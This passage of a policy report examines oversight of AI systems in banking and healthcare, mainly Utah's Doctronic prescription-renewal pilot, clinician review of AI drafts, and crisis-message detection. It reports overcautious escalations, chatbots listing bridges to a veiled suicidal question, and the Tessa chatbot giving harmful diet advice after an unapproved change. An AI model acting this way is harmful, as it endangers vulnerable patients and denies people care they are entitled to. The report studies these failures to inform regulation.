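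*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress for tougher rules, whereas the agencies left agents out of their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

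The reply is that agents left out of one document are still supervised. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative and agentic tools remain subject to banks' general risk-management and governance expectations. Harker (2026) contends in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have usable tools. A rule specifically about agents could also miss the risk. In a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, the vendor Certavixx Technologies compares one model in three jobs that need very different controls: summarising research, recommending loans to an underwriter and executing payments.

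The reply is convincing on responsibility. A bank that pays the wrong person has to deal with the loss and the complaint under existing law, whatever prepared the payment. It is weaker on testing. Suppose a bank wants to show that its assistant picks the wrong payee in fewer than one in 10,000 transfers. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent tests would be $0.9999^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, the bank needs

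$$0.9999^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge 29{,}956$$

The bank would have to run about 30,000 realistic tests without error, and probably repeat them when the supplier changed the model. An assistant that prepared a million transfers a day could still get up to 100 wrong. The OCC leaves the amount of testing to judgement, depending on how much is at stake. The daily limit on Jonas's account needs only a few tests around €2,000, and they remain valid when the model changes.

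## Healthcare

Healthcare products use code to enforce limits that can be exact, such as which drugs they may handle, and depend on clinicians for much of the rest. A company can't look up whether a patient should keep taking a drug the way a bank checks a payment against a daily limit, because her kidneys may have got worse since the last prescription, or she may have become pregnant. Refusing to renew a prescription isn't safe either, because a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets may have a stroke.

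### One renewal in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask a chatbot from Doctronic, a telehealth company, to renew a prescription. The state has waived some of its licensing rules for a trial period. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

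Suppose Maria takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure and has no refills left:

1. She proves her identity through an outside service.
2. She photographs the pill bottle. Software reads the drug and dose from the label and checks that the name is hers.
3. Doctronic looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If another doctor has since raised her dose to 20 mg, the case goes to a physician.
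4. The chatbot asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, a commercial drug database screens for interactions and allergies.
5. The system compares all this with clinical guidelines. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalates the case to a physician.

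Maria can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. Doctronic has to log every decision point, and Maria must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

The product may renew only drugs on an approved list. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, such as opioids. The signed list has 192 entries, while later reports give 191 or "about 190". The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and a headache pill containing the sedative butalbital, which may explain the difference.

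### What pharmacy records leave out

If Maria's doctor told her last month to stop taking lisinopril, the pharmacy record may still show an active prescription, and the chatbot would not have this information unless she mentioned it. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged this gap and considered requiring Doctronic to obtain patients' health records from their usual providers. It recommended a weaker rule, under which Doctronic encourages patients to share their records or have a free video visit and notes the reason if they decline.

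The office argued that a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also pointed out that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist is already allowed to give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. But the office conceded that missing information matters most for long-term illnesses, which are the ones the pilot covers.

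The office argued in part that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the same memorandum undermines this by proposing laboratory tests for four drugs on the list: the diuretic chlorthalidone and the blood-clot drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. Before each renewal of a blood-clot drug, the chatbot would also have to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine and planned surgery, among other things. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Code can enforce that rule exactly, but the rule still depends on the patient answering correctly.

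### How much physicians review

The pilot has three phases, and accounts of them differ. The table compares the signed agreement with what the state has published since.

| Phase | Signed agreement | Later state documents |
|---|---|---|
| One | A physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy | The same review, until each group of medicines reaches 250 prescriptions and the state approves the next phase |
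| Two | A physician reviews every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards | A clinician reviews renewals soon after they go out |
| Three | Physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Physicians review a random sample |

The change to phase one appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In January, Fortune (2026) had reported a threshold of 250 renewals per category of medicine, followed by review of 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives 10% for phase two. If the 10% figure is right, physicians would check about 100 of the first 1,000 unsupervised renewals, but the agreement requires them to check all 1,000.

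Counting by group is an improvement, because under the original rule the pilot could have left phase one after little more than one prescription per drug. If the groups are the nine classes in the signed list, they now need at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions in total. Even if a group passed 250 reviews without a dangerous renewal, its true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as 1.2%, by the same arithmetic as for the bank's transfers. At that rate, 20,000 renewals would include 240 dangerous ones.

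### The first five months

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases and otherwise asked for more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed the other 9%. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

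For every 1,000 requests, the system would therefore recommend about 720 renewals. The first physician would approve 655, the second would approve another 43, and neither would approve the remaining 22. Of the 280 escalated cases, about 87 would not have needed a physician.

The review process limits how reassuring the 97% approval rate is. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the rate. Both physicians also judged renewals on the information the chatbot had gathered, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about a symptom.

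The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, so the percentages are hard to interpret. With 100 recommended renewals, a 97% result would be consistent with a true rate of about 91% to 99%. With 1,000, the range would be about 96% to 98%.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, states that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but such agreement doesn't show how patients fared. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months after launch, says that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as minor-to-moderate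 risk at most.

Unnecessary escalations create pressure to loosen the limits, as false refusals do elsewhere. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Utah welcomes the caution in a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, and adds, "we aren't rushing to see that happen."

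### The security test and the call to stop

The three-month update also mentions a test by outside security specialists, who found "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". The state replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The first point doesn't address the finding, since someone trying to trick the system isn't a typical user. The second point is stronger, and the identity check and the requirement for an existing prescription also limit what a dishonest patient could obtain, if they work as described.

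On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and they argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, later said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that blood thinners, for example, can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months.

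The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That is a good answer for phase one but doesn't cover phase two, when renewals reach the pharmacy before anyone reviews them. The American College of Physicians objected to that step. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argued that renewals often need individual judgement and are not low-risk paperwork.

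The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has measured how often ordinary renewals go wrong. If overworked doctors approve unsuitable renewals 3% of the time, a system that does so 2% of the time would be an improvement. Patients who go without medicine because they can't get an appointment are also harmed. The evidence before launch was a study by company scientists of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's main diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. The study didn't compare the system's renewal decisions with doctors' decisions, and diagnosing a new illness is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still suitable.

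An expiring prescription also gives doctors a reason to see a patient and check for other problems. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) warns that automatic renewals could remove that reason.

### Who answers for a renewal

A Doctronic physician will be the named prescriber even after physicians stop reviewing each renewal, according to Drug Topics (2026). The name identifies someone to complain to, but it doesn't show that this person reviewed the renewal. The log therefore needs separate entries for the named prescriber and the reviewer, if there was one.

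Utah's documents also conflict on what it means to be the named prescriber. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assures patients that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber.

Patients keep the right to sue. Doctronic's terms of service had stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and no longer applying the cap to renewals. It now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry insurance that covers the AI or to self-insure.

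Doctronic told reporters in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Seven months after launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026, and continuing past that date required a new state decision. Utah has authorised other pilots. Legion Health and August AI also renew prescriptions, while Nolla Health may diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams, which goes beyond what Doctronic is allowed to do.

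### Drafts that a clinician sends

In phase one, the AI proposes and a physician approves. Hospitals already use the same arrangement to answer patient messages. A patient writes through the hospital's website, a model drafts a reply, and a doctor or nurse edits and sends it. The model cannot send anything itself, so a mistake reaches the patient only if the doctor or nurse misses it.

Physicians often miss errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 practising primary care physicians answer simulated patient messages with the help of drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician dealt with all four. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. In practice,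 doctors know some of their patients, which may help them notice an error, but they also have less time than volunteers in a study.

In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (2024), cancer specialists assessed GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented patients. They considered 58% of the drafts fit to send unchanged. They judged that about 7% risked severe harm if nobody edited them, and that one risked death, mostly because the drafts got the urgency of the problem wrong. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but reviewers who see fewer errors may check less carefully and miss those that remain.

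These results affect how to read Utah's 91%, because a physician who first sees a recommendation to renew may accept it when she would have decided otherwise on her own. Doctronic or the state could test for this by including cases with a known problem, such as a patient on a blood thinner who mentions black stools, and counting how many the reviewers catch. They could also have some physicians decide before seeing the recommendation.

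Checking drafts carefully uses up some of the time they are supposed to save. At UC San Diego Health, Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that physicians with access to drafts spent about 22% longer reading messages and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. If code inserts test results and appointment times, as it inserts the shop's refund amounts, the clinician can concentrate on the advice, particularly whether the patient needs to be seen today.

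Since January 2025, California has required health providers to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, unless a licensed professional read and reviewed it first. The law includes no measure of how carefully the professional read the message.

### Fixed responses to signs of suicidal intent

When a message suggests suicidal intent, waiting for a clinician to edit a draft could take too long, and a reply written freely by the model could do harm. In many products, therefore, if a classifier or a list of phrases detects danger, the host program discards the model's reply, shows a fixed text with a crisis number (988 in the United States) and, where staff are available, transfers the conversation to them.

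Software often can't reliably detect when to show a fixed crisis message. A list of phrases will catch "I want to kill myself" but miss someone who has just lost their job and asks which bridges in New York are taller than 25 metres. Researchers at Stanford put that question to chatbots in 2025, and some answered with a list of bridges.

A trained detector can do much better. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health crisis chat messages* (Swaminathan and colleagues, 2023) describes one at a large telehealth company. It filtered messages by keyword, then scored them with a simple statistical model. In a month of 102,471 real messages, it caught 98% of the crisis messages, and 66% of its alerts were correct, which works out to about 50 false alarms for every 100 real crises. Specialists saw the urgent messages within 8 to 13 minutes, compared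 with nine hours before, and that benefit justifies reading some false alarms.

The same detector would be much harder to staff on a general-purpose chatbot, where crises are rarer. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, a trigger that caught 98% of those and misfired on 1% of the others would raise 490 correct alerts and 9,995 false ones. Staff could not practically take over 10,000 conversations, but showing a crisis number that often costs almost nothing, so a company can use a low threshold for the fixed text and a higher one for the handover to staff. Even the text can be a problem if it keeps interrupting someone who only wants to talk about a friend's death.

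Tests of finished products have found that the triggers for crisis responses are erratic. Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) sent increasingly serious messages to 29 mental-health chatbots. None met the researchers' full criteria for an adequate response, and 48% failed even a relaxed version. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions, and found that its crisis banner appeared more often when patients described no specific method of self-harm than when they did. Ramaswamy told The Guardian that when a simulated patient mentioned having thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared every time. When the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same message, it appeared in none of 16 attempts. A company should therefore test its trigger with irrelevant text around the dangerous sentence, and repeat the test whenever the model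 changes.

#### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, shows what can happen when no person is available to take over from a chatbot. In March 2023, shortly after its helpline staff voted to unionize, the charity told them the helpline would close. Nearly 70,000 people had contacted the helpline in the previous year. The charity planned to direct people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa.

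Researchers had designed Tessa to deliver a short prevention course using prewritten replies, not to replace a helpline. A trial with about 700 women had found that it reduced concerns about weight and body shape. In May, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa down before the helpline's closing date.

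Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added generative AI to it. The charity said it had not approved the change, while Cass said its contract allowed it. The evidence from the trial no longer applied, because the trial had tested a program that could only send approved text. A health provider that relies on fixed replies needs a contract that bars the supplier from changing how those replies are produced without the provider's consent, and tests that would detect such a change.

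Some states now regulate crisis responses directly. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal messages that includes referring users to a crisis service. A protocol can meet this requirement and still miss a user who expresses suicidal intent indirectly, for example by asking about bridges.

### US rules on health records and decision-support software

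Under the Security Rule of HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, hospitals, insurers and their contractors must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. They must also give each user a unique identifier and review the logs regularly. The rule doesn't specify what fields a log entry must contain or require a hash chain.

An assistant that drafts replies to patients needs its own identifier in the audit log. Otherwise, the hundreds of records it opens under a nurse's login could hide the one she opened to look up a neighbour. Each entry should also name the clinician and the patient request the assistant was handling. HIPAA requires organisations to keep certain security documentation for six years. It doesn't state outright that this includes every access log, so many organisations keep the logs that long to be safe. HIPAA usually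 doesn't cover a wellness chatbot that people use on their own.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA's 2022 guidance expected such software to offer a list of options. In January 2026, the FDA revised the guidance to say that it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

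A tool that suggests a treatment to a doctor and shows its reasons may qualify for the exemption. The FDA's condition is that the doctor can review the reasons, but Biro and colleagues' results suggest that many doctors won't. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify, because no professional makes the decision. Phase two of the Utah pilot seems to fall outside the exemption for the same reason, since the renewal goes to the pharmacy before a physician sees it.

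Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of practising medicine, which states regulate. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and the agency said only that it had not authorised any AI chatbots. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, considers the law unsettled. It points to a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval, which would probably be unnecessary if the law clearly allowed this already.
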